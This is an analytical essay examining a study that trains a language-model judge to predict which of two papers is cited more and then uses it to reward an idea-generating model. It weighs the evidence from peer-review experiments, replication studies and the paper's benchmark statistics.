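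The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Even if the removed votes had been pure noise, the filter would have selected exactly those that contradicted the reward model, and a model trained on them would have learned the opposite preferences. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the removed votes were dissenting opinions or careless clicks. Removing citation pairs that contradict a strong language model's predictions would create the same problem, because some of those pairs would be the most useful for training the judge.

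Models trained only on StackExchange's mathematics board did about as well on general tests as models trained on the whole site. A community's preferences can therefore carry over to subjects outside the training data, at least among people who vote under similar rules. This result is more encouraging for a dataset that is 83 percent physics.

### Review scores and later citations

Citations and expert reviews should agree if both measure quality well. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, checked this with papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference whose programme they chaired in 2014. That year they had sent about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions to two independent committees. The committees reached different decisions on 43 of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted,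 although with such a small sample the true figure could be anywhere from about 38 to 64 percent. If the committees had accepted papers at random, it would have been about a quarter.

The chairs of the 2021 conference repeated the experiment. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that, again, about half of the accepted papers would have changed. *Auctions and Peer Prediction for Academic Peer Review* (2021) describes such a system as noticeably better than random but with a lot of room for improvement.

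To find out where the disagreement comes from, Cortes and Lawrence split each score into three parts:

score = quality that all reviewers see + the reviewer's general leniency + the reviewer's own opinion of this paper

The variances of the three parts came out at 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Once they had corrected for leniency, about half of the variation in a single reviewer's scores was personal opinion. Averaging helps. With n reviewers, the shared part makes up this fraction of the variance in the average:

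1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/n)

For one reviewer this is 0.50, and for three it is 0.75. The model therefore predicts a correlation of about 0.75 between the average scores of two committees with three reviewers each. Cortes and Lawrence observed a correlation of 0.55. They consider this consistent with their model, but they compare it with the single-reviewer figure of 0.50. The committees agreed less than the model predicts for three reviewers, perhaps because reviewers' opinions depend on factors the model leaves out.

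Seven years later, Cortes and Lawrence looked up the papers' citations. They used the logarithm of the count so that a few famous papers wouldn't dominate the results. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between review score and citations was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They also traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, most of which had appeared elsewhere, and found a correlation of 0.22. One rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones. They conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

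The zero correlation may be partly a statistical effect. The conference accepted papers largely on these scores, so accepted papers have a narrow range of scores, which weakens correlations. This can't be the full explanation, since two other ratings did predict the citations of the same 414 papers. Ratings of potential impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations, and reviewers' confidence in their own assessments had the highest, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers are more confident about clearly written papers and that clear writing also attracts citations. If they are right, clarity could partly explain why a judge trained on citations can also predict review scores.

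These papers all came from one conference in one year, so they were in effect already matched by field and date, but reviewers' judgments still differed from citation counts. That difference doesn't show which was wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that consistency isn't correctness, since two committees that accepted papers based on the length of their reference lists would agree perfectly. Similarly, a citation count could be a very stable measure of something other than quality.

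### Findings that fail to replicate

Replication is a firmer test of a paper's quality than a reviewer's opinion. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) used three projects that had repeated experiments from leading psychology journals, leading economics journals, and *Nature* and *Science*. For 80 of these studies, they compared the replication result with the original paper's citations up to the end of 2019. Papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year.

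Critical references don't explain the difference, because only 12 percent of a sample of papers that cited the failed findings after the replication results came out mentioned the failure. Papers that cited the failed findings averaged 25.6 citations, against 23.7 for papers that cited the successful ones, so it wasn't only obscure authors who cited the failed findings. Chance could easily explain the small gap between the two averages.

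Before the replications, experts bet on the outcomes and predicted well which findings would hold up. The findings they doubted had more citations, so the experts' direct judgements were a better guide to reliability than citations were. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest that editors and referees accept weaker evidence when a result is interesting, but they say their data can't establish the cause.

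Results from other studies are more mixed. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that the failure reduced citations by an average of 14 percent over 14 years, so a paper that would have received 50 citations a year would still receive 43. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had found no significant change, but their data ended within a few years of the replications, and Clark and colleagues found that the decline grew with time. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* finds that citations don't predict replicability in either direction. *Bayesian estimation reveals that reproducible models in Systems Biology get more citations* finds that papers from 2013 to 2020 whose computer models other researchers could reproduce had on average 3.4 more citations,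 or about 30 percent more, than papers whose models they could not.

The difference between these fields may come from how researchers use each other's work. A systems biologist who wants to extend a published model has to run it first and soon discovers whether it works, while a psychologist can cite a striking effect without trying to reproduce it. If this explanation is right, citations are better evidence of quality in fields where citing a result usually means using it. Parts of physics and computer science are probably like this, and Tong and colleagues' categories don't include psychology, so Serra-Garcia and Gneezy's result may not apply to most of the training pairs.

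Where the problem exists, matching won't remove it, because Serra-Garcia and Gneezy still found the citation gap after controlling for field and several features of each study. The pairing rule wouldn't remove it either. If an unreliable paper has 400 citations and a reliable one has 247, the difference is 38 percent of the higher count, which is large enough for the pair to enter the training data with the unreliable paper as the winner.

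### Novel work and short windows

A citation count also depends on when it is taken. In *Bias against Novelty in Science*, Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016) examined how long unusual papers take to gain recognition. They called a paper novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had cited together, and they gave more weight to combinations of journals from distant fields. In their summary for VoxEU, they report that only 11 percent of 1,056,936 articles from 2001 made any new combination. They classed papers as highly novel if they were in the top 1 percent of their field on this measure.

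Wang, Veugelers and Stephan found that, over 14 years, the citations of highly novel papers varied more than those of ordinary papers. Highly novel papers also had 40 percent higher odds of reaching the most-cited 1 percent, so if an ordinary paper's chance is 1 percent, a highly novel paper's is about 1.4 percent. In citation counts covering less than three years, however, highly novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited. Their advantage appeared in the fourth year and then grew. Moderately novel papers took at least nine years to gain a clear advantage.

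Pairing papers of the same age gives both the same amount of time to gain recognition, but that time may be too short. Training papers from 2010 have probably had long enough. Papers from 2023 and 2024 had been out for less than three years when Tong and colleagues' collection ended, and the 2025 papers in their test of future predictions had been out for eighteen months at most. A judge that always preferred the more conventional paper could score well on recent pairs but prove wrong ten years later. Tong and colleagues could reduce this problem by training only on older papers, but the judge would then learn less about current topics.

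Matching by field has a different weakness, which is that two papers from one subcategory can have quite different audiences, one of them mostly outside that subcategory. The highly novel papers owed their success to other fields and were not especially likely to be among the most cited in their own. A total citation count does credit such papers for their outside readers, which is an advantage over asking only people in their own field.

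This evidence uses long-run citations as the standard. It shows that early citation counts predict later ones poorly, especially for unusual work. A paper that combines references to distant journals may still be bad.

### The case for using reception

Expert judgement is the obvious alternative to citations, but it is scarce. In 2014, NeurIPS needed 1,474 reviewers for 1,678 submissions. At that rate, reviewing the 2.1 million papers in Tong and colleagues' training pool would take about 1.8 million reviewers, each reading several papers. Citation counts also cover fields in which a developer would struggle to find even a few qualified raters.

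In Cortes and Lawrence's model, personal opinion makes up a quarter of the variance in the average of three reviewers' scores, but would make up only 1 percent with a hundred reviewers. A paper with a hundred citations has had the attention of many more specialists than a conference could assign to review it. Those specialists decided what to cite without knowing that anyone would use their choices to train a model.

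But citing authors aren't a hundred independent reviewers, since they read each other's reference lists, and the biases they share don't cancel out.

Developers could check at modest cost how well the citation labels match research quality. They could show specialists a few hundred matched pairs with the citation counts hidden, ask which paper is the better piece of research, and compare the answers with the labels. The most informative pairs would be those with small citation gaps and recent ones in which one paper is unusually novel. If specialists agreed with each other but not with the labels, more citation data wouldn't fix the problem.

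## The judge: predicting which paper is cited more

Citations give a model a definite target to learn, however well they measure quality. Scientific Judge starts as an ordinary chat model that can already compare two abstracts, and training makes it better at predicting which paper was cited more. Tong and colleagues trained eight versions from open models of different sizes, seven of them from Alibaba's Qwen family. The two main versions have 4 billion and 30 billion parameters.

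The prompt contains the titles, abstracts and publication dates of two papers, A and B. It gives today's date as December 10, 2025, and the question is which paper "has a higher citation count", with no mention of quality, importance or taste. The model writes out its reasoning, then answers A or B. A program checks the answer against the citation record and gives a reward of 1 or 0. The model answers each question eight times, and GRPO compares the eight rewards. A full run goes through the 720,341 pairs once, so the model writes nearly 5.8 million responses.

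The reward is 1 if the judge's answer is the right letter and 0 otherwise, however careful or muddled the comparison behind it. Training therefore reinforces whatever reasoning tends to lead to the right letter, whether or not a scientist would find it convincing.

### Verdicts without scores

A Bradley-Terry reward model gives each item a score, so if it ranks A above B and B above C, it must rank A above C. Scientific Judge reasons about each pair separately, without scores, so its verdicts can be inconsistent. Suppose the supervisor has a third proposal, on theory. The judge might prefer the training method to the data project because algorithms last, the data project to the theory because more people would use it, and the theory to the training method because it is more fundamental. Each verdict sounds reasonable, but together they form a cycle, so they don't rank the proposals.

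Language models do produce such circles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two older OpenAI models compare the answers that three chatbots gave to the same instruction, using four different trios of chatbots. The stronger judge, GPT-4-Turbo, gave circular verdicts on 4 to 8 percent of the instructions, and the weaker one, GPT-3.5-Turbo, on 21 to 23 percent. Tossing a coin for every comparison would give 25 percent. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were circular most often when the three chatbots were about equally good. Current models are probably more consistent, but the supervisor's proposals are also close in quality, and the judge has to rank groups of similar ideas when it serves as the reward for the idea generator.

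Comparing pairs is also slower. To rank 100 proposals, a scoring model reads each one once, whereas a judge that compares every pair has to make 4,950 comparisons. *NAIPv2* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2025) tested both designs on a related task, predicting the review scores of ICLR submissions. A model that scored each paper separately reached a correlation of 0.43 with the reviewers' scores, compared with 0.35 for a model that read two papers together and picked a winner. Neither model wrote out any reasoning, so the result may not apply to Scientific Judge, which can use its reasoning to draw on what it knows about a field.

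### Order-swapped accuracy

Language models often favour whichever item comes first. To guard against this, Tong and colleagues show the judge each test pair twice, the second time with the papers in the opposite order, and count the pair as correct only if both answers are right. This order-swapped accuracy is a stricter measure than ordinary accuracy, and blind strategies get very different scores on it:

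| Strategy | Order-swapped accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always answer A | 0% |
| Toss a coin for every answer | 25% |
| Toss a coin once per pair and stick with that paper | 50% |

The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 5.3 percent before training and 61.9 percent after. The first score is far worse than guessing. A model that ignored the papers and gave the same letter a little over 94 percent of the time would score about 5.3 percent. If training had taught the model only to ignore the order of the papers, its score would have risen to 50 percent without it learning anything about research. Most of the improvement could therefore come from losing a position bias. The 12 points above 50 are better evidence that it learned something about papers.

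Larger models start with less position bias, but part of their gains may also come from answering more consistently when the order of the papers is swapped. For example, a model might get 70 percent of pairs right in both orders and contradict itself on another 20 percent. If it saw each pair in only one order, it would be right 80 percent of the time on average, because one of its two contradictory answers is always correct. If training made it consistent without improving its knowledge, its order-swapped accuracy could rise from 70 to 80 percent. The share of pairs on which each model contradicts itself, before and after training, would show how much of its gain comes from consistency.

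### The main test

The main test consists of 1,000 pairs of papers that don't appear in the training data. The two papers in a pair differ by at least 32 citations and by at least half of the higher count, so the gaps are wider than in training. The table gives order-swapped accuracy in percent for the Qwen models, including versions that Tong and colleagues trained on computer science pairs alone:

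| Starting model | Before training | After training on all fields | After training on computer science only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 5.3 | 61.9 | 55.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 28.0 | 72.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 50.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 58.2 | 79.9 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 63.5 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 58.1 | 77.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 69.7 | 82.7 | 76.4 |

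The best judge, built on the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, rose from 69.7 to 82.7. The strongest commercial model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, scored 81.6 without training on citation pairs. Tong and colleagues conclude that their judge surpasses every model they compared it with.

A lead of 1.1 points is too small to support that, and the two models are best treated as tied. The standard error of the judge's score is √(0.827 × 0.173 / 1,000), or about 1.2 points, so its true accuracy on such pairs could easily be anywhere from 80 to 85 percent. The judge was right on 827 pairs and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 816. Because both answered the same questions, a sharper comparison uses only the pairs that one got right and the other got wrong. A lead of 11 would be significant at the usual 5 percent level only if there were 31 or fewer of these. Each model missed more than 170 pairs,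 so they would have had to make nearly all the same mistakes for the lead to be significant.

GPT-5.4 Thinking did better in computer science, with 87.5 percent against 83.5 percent for Scientific Judge. The test appears to contain 248 pairs from computer science, 204 from mathematics, 340 from physics and 208 from other fields, judging by the field scores in OpenMOSS's *SciJudge-4B-2605*, the page for the released 4-billion-parameter judge. On those counts, the difference in computer science is only ten pairs, which could also be chance. Outside computer science, Scientific Judge got 620 of the 752 pairs right and GPT-5.4 Thinking got 599.

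The trained judge gets 130 more pairs right than the model it started from, a gain far too large to be luck. Anyone can now download a model that predicts citations about as well as GPT-5.4 Thinking, which is useful in itself. But GPT-5.4 Thinking, a strong general model, does this task with no special training. In the first version of the paper, the judge scored 80.6, and its closest rival, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 4.9 points lower.

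### What more data adds

For the two Qwen3 models, Tong and colleagues find that each doubling of the number of training pairs adds roughly the same number of percentage points to accuracy. Training on computer science also improved accuracy in other fields, which they take as evidence that the learned judgement generalises. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 64.4 to 70.9 percent in physics, from 79.9 to 83.3 in mathematics and from 63.9 to 71.2 in the remaining fields.

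More surprisingly, the table shows that the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model did as well after training on 75,530 computer science pairs as after training on nearly ten times as many pairs from every field. Trained only on computer science, it reached 79.1 percent in physics. The 14-billion-parameter model shows almost the same pattern. Training seems to have taught these two models to use knowledge they already had, such as which topics have large audiences, and perhaps also to answer consistently. Training didn't noticeably add to the 30-billion-parameter judge's general knowledge either, since its score on a test of factual recall rose by only 0.3 points, to 20.0 percent.

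By contrast, the Qwen3 models did learn something from the other fields. When trained only on computer science, the larger one scored 6.3 points lower and the smaller one 8.4 points lower. The paper doesn't explain why the two families differ, and any single account of what the judge learns, whether general judgement or facts about each field, would have to fit both.

### Hindsight

Predicting which paper is cited more is easier for a judge that already knows how the papers were received. One pair in the main test sets the Open3D software library against a method for adding detail to three-dimensional scans, and the judge's reasoning includes the claim that Open3D had more than 10,000 citations by 2025. In another pair, from 2010, the judge prefers a technique for identifying heavy particles at the Large Hadron Collider because the technique "has become a standard tool". Both claims come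 from the starting model's training text. The judge has no such information about the supervisor's two proposals, because they have no history yet.

Memorization of individual papers may not matter much on average. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) measures how strongly a language model has memorized a paper and finds a correlation of only 0.15 with citations. But the main test selects pairs with large citation gaps, so it contains many famous papers, which a model is most likely to have memorized.

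The test on papers from 2025 is a better check of whether the judge depends on hindsight. It has 904 pairs of papers, each from the same month and the same arXiv subcategories. The citation counts in each pair differ by at least half of the higher count, and by at least 32 in computer science and physics or 12 elsewhere. The 30-billion-parameter judge improved from 71.7 to 83.1 percent, about the same as on the main test. On the 194 pairs from September to December 2025, after both Qwen3 starting models were publicly released, it improved from 69.6 to 81.4 percent. Those models couldn't have read about the reception of these later papers, so the judge doesn't depend on hindsight.

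This control leaves little time for citations to accumulate. The papers from September to December had been out for less than eleven months when Tong and colleagues counted their citations. The judge can evidently predict which new papers will gain citations quickly, but the definition of taste refers to long-term impact, and unusual work tends to start slowly.

### Other measures and other fields

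The judge's accuracy on different tests isn't comparable because the gaps between the paired papers differ. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the same judge picks the stronger paper 73 percent of the time when the two papers' scores differ by 1 and 95 percent when they differ by 3. A test that keeps only pairs with wide gaps will produce high accuracy even for a mediocre judge.

| Test | Pairs | Minimum gap | 30 billion: before and after | 4 billion: before and after |
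|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR review scores | 611 | Top tenth against bottom tenth | 76.8 → 88.5 | 65.3 → 79.4 |
| Altmetric attention scores | 599 | 96 points and 50% of the higher score | 78.1 → 86.3 | 70.5 → 82.6 |
| Citations of biology preprints | 160 | 24 citations and 75% of the higher count | 65.0 → 70.6 | 53.1 → 56.3 |

The ICLR test pairs only the best-reviewed papers with the worst-reviewed, with a median gap of 6.1 points. This weakens what looks like the best evidence of judgement. In the example Tong and colleagues give, a paper on the logical power of graph neural networks has an average rating of 10, and a paper that builds a list of emotional words in Amharic has a rating of 0. Many people with a little knowledge of the conference would get that right. The pairing also didn't match papers by topic.

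In the same example, the judge's reasoning addresses which paper ICLR was more likely to accept in 2020, and begins by listing what the conference values, including theoretical depth and relevance to neural networks. So the question had changed along with the label, and the judge wasn't simply applying its citation forecast. The result shows that training on citations made the judge better at answering this new question, but not that reviewers prefer the papers the judge predicts will be cited more.

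Biology is the hardest test, because the test papers come from bioRxiv and the training data contains no papers from that archive. The judge scored lowest here, although the two papers in a pair differed by a median of 134 citations. The larger model's gain of 5.6 points amounts to nine pairs out of 160, and the smaller model's gain to five, so chance could account for both. The first version of the paper reported a much larger gain for the larger model, from 45.0 to 71.2 percent. Most of that gain disappeared in the revision because the untrained model's score rose by 20 points, while the trained judge's score hardly changed.

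### Same professor, similar topic

A judge could predict citations by recognising famous laboratories or fashionable topics. To test this, Tong and colleagues built two more sets of paper pairs that hold one of these factors roughly constant.

For the first set, they used CSRankings, a ranking of computer science departments, to identify professors and their papers from 2015 to 2024. Each of the 541 pairs contains two papers by the same professor, from the same three-month period and in the same subcategories. Their citation counts differ by at least 12 and by at least half of the higher count. For the second set, they turned each paper's title and abstract into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. Similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in exactly the same direction. The 245 pairs have a similarity of at least 0.70, with a median of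 0.749, and a median gap of 64 citations.

Training raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 points across both sets and both main models. On the first set, the gains can't come only from recognising a well-known professor or university, since both papers share them. On the second, they can't come only from picking the more fashionable of two distant topics.

The controls don't rule out subtler versions of both explanations. A professor may write one paper with two students and another with forty engineers at Google, and the abstract of the second may name a Google product. That pair would still qualify for the first set, which also allows a difference in topic within a subcategory. In the second set, two papers with a similarity of 0.749 may still be about different things, and their authors aren't matched. A report on a famous chatbot could be paired with a university group's paper on a similar but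 unknown one. Neither set holds both fame and topic constant. The controls also can't rule out that part of the gain comes from answering more consistently, which would help on any set of pairs.

### What the judge writes

The judge's published reasoning gives some idea of which cues it uses. One pair from July 2025 compares StructSense, a system for extracting organised information from documents, with Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models. The reasoning describes StructSense as having a clear technical innovation and open-source code, and the Gemini report as closer to a product announcement. The judge still predicts, correctly, that the Gemini report has more citations, and gives its "brand power" as a reason.

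In another pair, the Chinese company Moonshot describes how it trained its Kimi k1.5 model by reinforcement learning. The competing paper presents a method for teaching neural networks to obey logical rules about sequences of events, with computer-checked proofs that the method is correct. The judge calls the second paper rigorous and valuable but chooses Kimi because it belongs to a "trending and highly competitive area", and is again right about which paper is cited more. Tong and colleagues commend the judge for not "overvaluing technical rigor in a niche subfield". The judge has learned to discount such rigour, which helps it predict citations, but the supervisor might be looking for it.

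Some of the judge's reasons are about a paper's usefulness rather than the attention it might get. When the judge picks the particle-identification technique over a narrower way of measuring an asymmetry, the reason in its output is that the technique suits many kinds of analysis, which a physicist might well say too.

In what may be the most revealing case, the larger judge compared a paper that introduces a benchmark and a new method for spotting unfamiliar images with an overview of YOLOv11, the latest version of a popular object-detection system. It described YOLO as highly popular but chose the benchmark paper, partly because the other paper only reviewed somebody else's model. A referee would probably have found that reasonable. But the overview had more citations, so the answer counted as a mistake, and in training the same reasoning would have received a reward of 0.

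One pair of mathematics papers shows why the judges' written explanations shouldn't be trusted too much. The 4-billion-parameter judge chose a paper proving the Yoneda lemma, a basic result of category theory, in a modern setting. It argued that this result was foundational and that the competing work on derived categories was more niche. The 30-billion-parameter judge made the opposite argument and chose the paper on derived categories, which was cited more. Both arguments are fluent, and most readers couldn't tell from the text which prediction was right.

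The judge's written reasoning is limited evidence of how it chooses. Because the prompt is about citation counts, even a wise scientist would mention brands and trends, so the judge's mentioning them doesn't show that it lacks better cues. The reward also never depended on the reasoning, so the reasons the judge writes may not be the ones that determined its choice.

### Judgement or attention

Tong and colleagues conclude that the judge has learned a component of scientific taste that transfers across years, fields and measures of reception. But it may only have learned what attracts attention. Large audiences, famous names and easily reused tools raise citation counts in every field, and will still do so next year. The judge's success on Altmetric scores fits either explanation, because journalists and social media users may notice good work but also notice famous names such as Google.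 A judge that had learned only what attracts attention should do especially well on those scores.

Zhao and colleagues provide some evidence that predicting impact and predicting reviews are separate skills. Their model, NAIPv2, is an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on pairs of ICLR submissions from the same topic cluster and year, where the preferred paper is the one with better reviews. They compare it with their earlier NAIPv1, which learned to predict an impact score based on citations. Both read titles and abstracts. The figures are rank correlations:

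| Model | Learned from | Correlation with ICLR review scores | Correlation with citation impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAIPv1 | Citation impact | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| NAIPv2 | Review scores | 0.43 | 0.28 |

The review test covers 1,029 submissions from 2025, including all the middling papers that Tong and colleagues left out of their test. On this more realistic range, the model trained on citations was only slightly better than chance at separating accepted papers from rejected ones.

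When Zhao and colleagues retrained NAIPv1's design on review scores, its correlation with reviews rose only from 0.18 to 0.24, so most of the gap to NAIPv2's 0.43 comes from the better method rather than the labels. The last column is stronger evidence that the choice of labels matters. The better method, trained on review scores, predicted impact much less well than the weaker method trained on citations, although the comparison is imperfect because NAIPv2 was trained on only one conference. Giving NAIPv2 more of each paper didn't help, and adding the introduction lowered its correlation with reviews from 0.43 to 0.32. This makes it less likely that a fuller text would improve Tong and colleagues' judge, as they suggest it might.

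Separating the two accounts requires pairs of papers on which they make opposite predictions. Researchers could find these through a blind comparison by specialists, like the one that could check the citation labels, and keep the pairs where the specialists agree with each other but prefer the less cited paper. They would then ask the model, before and after training, which paper is the better piece of research. After training, the model should agree with the specialists more often if citation training teaches judgement, and less often if it teaches the model what attracts attention. With 200 such pairs, a change of ten percentage points would be about two standard errors. If specialists contradict the citation count a quarter of the time, finding 200 pairs would take about 800 comparisons. Researchers should also repeat the test with the original question about citations, since the judge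 answers that question when it rewards the idea generator.

A second experiment would edit the abstracts. Some copies would replace *Gemini 2.5* with an invented name and leave every claim about the model unchanged. Others would keep the name but make the research worse, for instance by removing its comparison with earlier methods. A judge of research should change its verdict when the work gets worse but not when only the name changes, while a model that predicts attention should respond to the name and not to the quality of the work. *LLM4Impact* (2026) includes a related study that tests a citation predictor by changing a paper's authors, year, venue and references. Scientific Judge would probably respond to both kinds of edit, and we would learn more about its taste by comparing the sizes of the two effects than by running another test on pairs with wide gaps. OpenMOSS has published the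 judge, so any group that can recruit the specialists could run both experiments.

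## The idea generator: training against the judge

Tong and colleagues trained two versions of Scientific Thinker, starting from 30-billion- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering. Both learned from the verdicts of the 4-billion-parameter Scientific Judge, which was worse at predicting citations than the other main judge.

Training repeats these steps for each seed paper:

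1. The policy reads the title and abstract of the seed paper. The prompt asks for a follow-up idea with high potential impact, and allows the policy to change the method, the task or the whole subject.
2. The policy writes eight ideas, each in the form of a title and an abstract.
3. Scientific Judge compares every idea with each of the other seven, which takes 28 comparisons.
4. Each idea's reward is the share of its seven contests that it won.
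5. GRPO makes the ideas that won more than half of their contests more probable, and the others less.

The 4,000 training seeds are highly cited papers from January to July 2025, and a full run produces 32,000 ideas and 112,000 verdicts. Starting from such papers places the generator in a busy research area, so it doesn't have to find one itself.

### A tournament of four

The arithmetic is easier to follow with four ideas than with eight. Suppose the judge's verdicts put them in a clear order:

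| Idea | Contests won | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 of 3 | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 of 3 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 of 3 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 of 3 | 0 | −1.34 |

The mean reward is one half and the standard deviation about 0.37, which gives the advantages in the last column.

The mean reward in every group is one half, however good the ideas are. Four ideas play six contests, and each contest has exactly one winner. Each win is worth a third of a point, so the four ideas share two points, an average of half a point each. The average is also one half for eight ideas. It therefore stays at one half throughout training, even if the ideas become much better or much worse. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used tournaments to train a model that writes long research reports. They warn against judging progress by the reward curve for this reason, and they measured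 progress with a separate test.

The winning idea in a weak group gets the same advantage as the winning idea in a strong one. The reward also ignores margins, so an idea that narrowly beats seven rivals scores the same as one that beats them by a wide margin.

The policy learns less from a group when the verdicts form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats A, and all three beat D. Then A, B and C each have two wins and an advantage of +0.58, while D has no wins and an advantage of −1.73. The policy learns to avoid ideas like D, but it doesn't learn to prefer any of the other three over the others.

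With eight ideas, dividing by the standard deviation has an odder effect. Each idea plays seven contests, so they can't all win half. In the most even result, four ideas win four contests and four win three. The two halves differ by only one win, yet their advantages are +1 and −1, so GRPO updates the model about as strongly as it would for a group with a clear ranking. If the uneven results are pure chance, these updates mostly cancel out over thousands of groups, but not if the judge has a slight, consistent preference for some irrelevant feature.

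*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that a judge's pairwise verdicts are circular more often when it reasons in writing first, as Scientific Judge does, even though its accuracy improves. Using the weaker of the two main judges for the reward probably makes cycles even more common.

### Why not score each idea?

A simpler design would have the judge score each idea. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *ArenaRL* that this tends to go wrong as the policy improves, because its answers become more alike and their scores bunch together, for example between 0.8 and 0.9. The judge's score for a single answer can vary by about as much between readings. GRPO then amplifies these small differences, so the policy learns from noise. They argue that direct comparison separates similar answers more reliably. They also judge every pair in both orders,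 whereas Tong and colleagues' 28 results per group amount to one verdict per pair.

Yang and colleagues tested the same win-rate reward that Scientific Thinker uses. On a benchmark of long research reports, it raised the score from 32.1 to 46.3 after one pass through the training data, compared with 42.8 for the best method that scored each report separately. After a second pass, the best separate-scoring method reached 50.7 and the win-rate reward 50.6. Comparing reports therefore helped early in training, although the same model supplied the rewards and graded the reports.

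The disadvantage of comparing every pair is that the number of comparisons grows quickly. Eight ideas need 28, but sixteen need 120 and sixty-four need 2,016. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) describes a scheme that needs fewer because it compares each new answer only with the current best, median and worst. Raw win rates would then depend on which opponents an answer was compared with, so the scheme converts the results into Bradley-Terry scores. Tong and colleagues avoid that problem by using groups small enough to compare every pair.

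### Trained against untrained

Tong and colleagues tested Scientific Thinker on 200 new seed papers from January to July 2025 and another 200 from August to December. The trained and untrained policies each wrote one idea per seed paper. Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) then chose the better idea by majority vote.

The seed paper in one published contest argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards mostly strengthens what a model can already do and narrows the range of solutions it produces. The untrained policy proposed making the model's answers more varied before this training. Scientific Thinker proposed a bonus during training for promising solutions the model rarely produces. All three voters chose the bonus. GLM-5's stated reason was that researchers adopt changes to a reward function more readily than methods that require retraining the underlying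 model. A supervisor might well agree, since a method that is easy to adopt is also easy for a student to test.

The table shows the percentage of contests that the trained policy won. As a control, Tong and colleagues also trained a policy against the judge's starting model, which had not been trained on citation pairs.

| Policy | Judge that supplied the reward | January–July seeds | August–December seeds |
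|---|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | Scientific Judge | 81.5 | 83.0 |
| 30 billion | Its starting model | 73.0 | 70.5 |
| 4 billion | Scientific Judge | 76.5 | 76.0 |

More than half of the larger policy's improvement can be achieved without citation data. Two equally good policies would each win half the contests, so the gain is the win rate minus 50 percent. With Scientific Judge, the larger policy gains 31.5 points on the earlier seeds and 33.0 on the later ones. With the starting model as judge, it gains 23.0 and 20.5 points. Citation training therefore accounts for 27 percent of the gain on the earlier seeds and 38 percent on the later ones. Those shares rise to 33 and 45 percent when the win rates are converted to Bradley-Terry scores, which have no ceiling at 100 percent.

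The advantage from training with Scientific Judge is probably real. Over all 400 seeds, the policy trained with it had a win rate 10.5 points higher than the control's, and the standard error of that difference is about 3 points. However, the comparison uses only one trained policy for each judge, and a second training run with either judge might give a different result.

It is less clear what the control policy learned. Its judge was much worse than Scientific Judge at predicting citations, but the policy won seven in ten contests. Perhaps a judge that predicts poorly can still provide a useful training signal, because its errors partly average out. Or perhaps much of the gain comes from features that language models in general prefer in an abstract, which would win votes here because the voters are also language models.

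Another control would be to pick the best of several ideas from the untrained policy, which would show how much the training adds to selection. If that policy wrote eight ideas and a judge that agreed perfectly with the voters picked the best, that idea would beat a ninth from the same policy eight times out of nine, or 89 percent of the time. So Scientific Thinker could reach 82 percent just by producing the untrained policy's better ideas more often.

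In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran this control for a system that learns to suit one researcher's taste. An OpenAI model played the researcher. The trained policy won 60 of 76 contests against single ideas from its starting model, and also 60 of 76 against the best of eight picked by the reward model. In this case training achieved something that selection did not, but the reward included several quality checks that Scientific Thinker's lacks.

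### Against other companies' models

Tong and colleagues also entered the 30-billion-parameter Scientific Thinker in contests with the three voting models themselves. The figures are again percentages of contests won:

| Rival | Untrained, January–July | Trained, January–July | Untrained, August–December | Trained, August–December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 37.5 | 61.0 | 36.0 | 59.0 |
| GLM-5 | 33.0 | 58.5 | 29.5 | 61.0 |
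| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.5 | 43.0 | 18.0 | 42.5 |

With 200 seeds, each of Scientific Thinker's win rates has a 95 percent margin of error of about 7 points. On the earlier seeds, its true win rate could be from 54 to 68 percent against GPT-5.2, from 52 to 65 against GLM-5, and from 36 to 50 against Gemini 3 Pro. Combining the two periods narrows the margin to about 5 points and gives win rates of 60, 60 and 43 percent, so Scientific Thinker beats GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but loses to Gemini 3 Pro.

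Tong and colleagues average the three results to 54.2 percent and describe the policy as comparable to strong models, which is fair. In their conclusion, though, they say its ideas have higher potential impact than those of strong models. That isn't true of Gemini 3 Pro, and the average depends on which rivals they chose. GPT-5.2 is also older than GPT-5.4 Thinking, which they compared with the judge.

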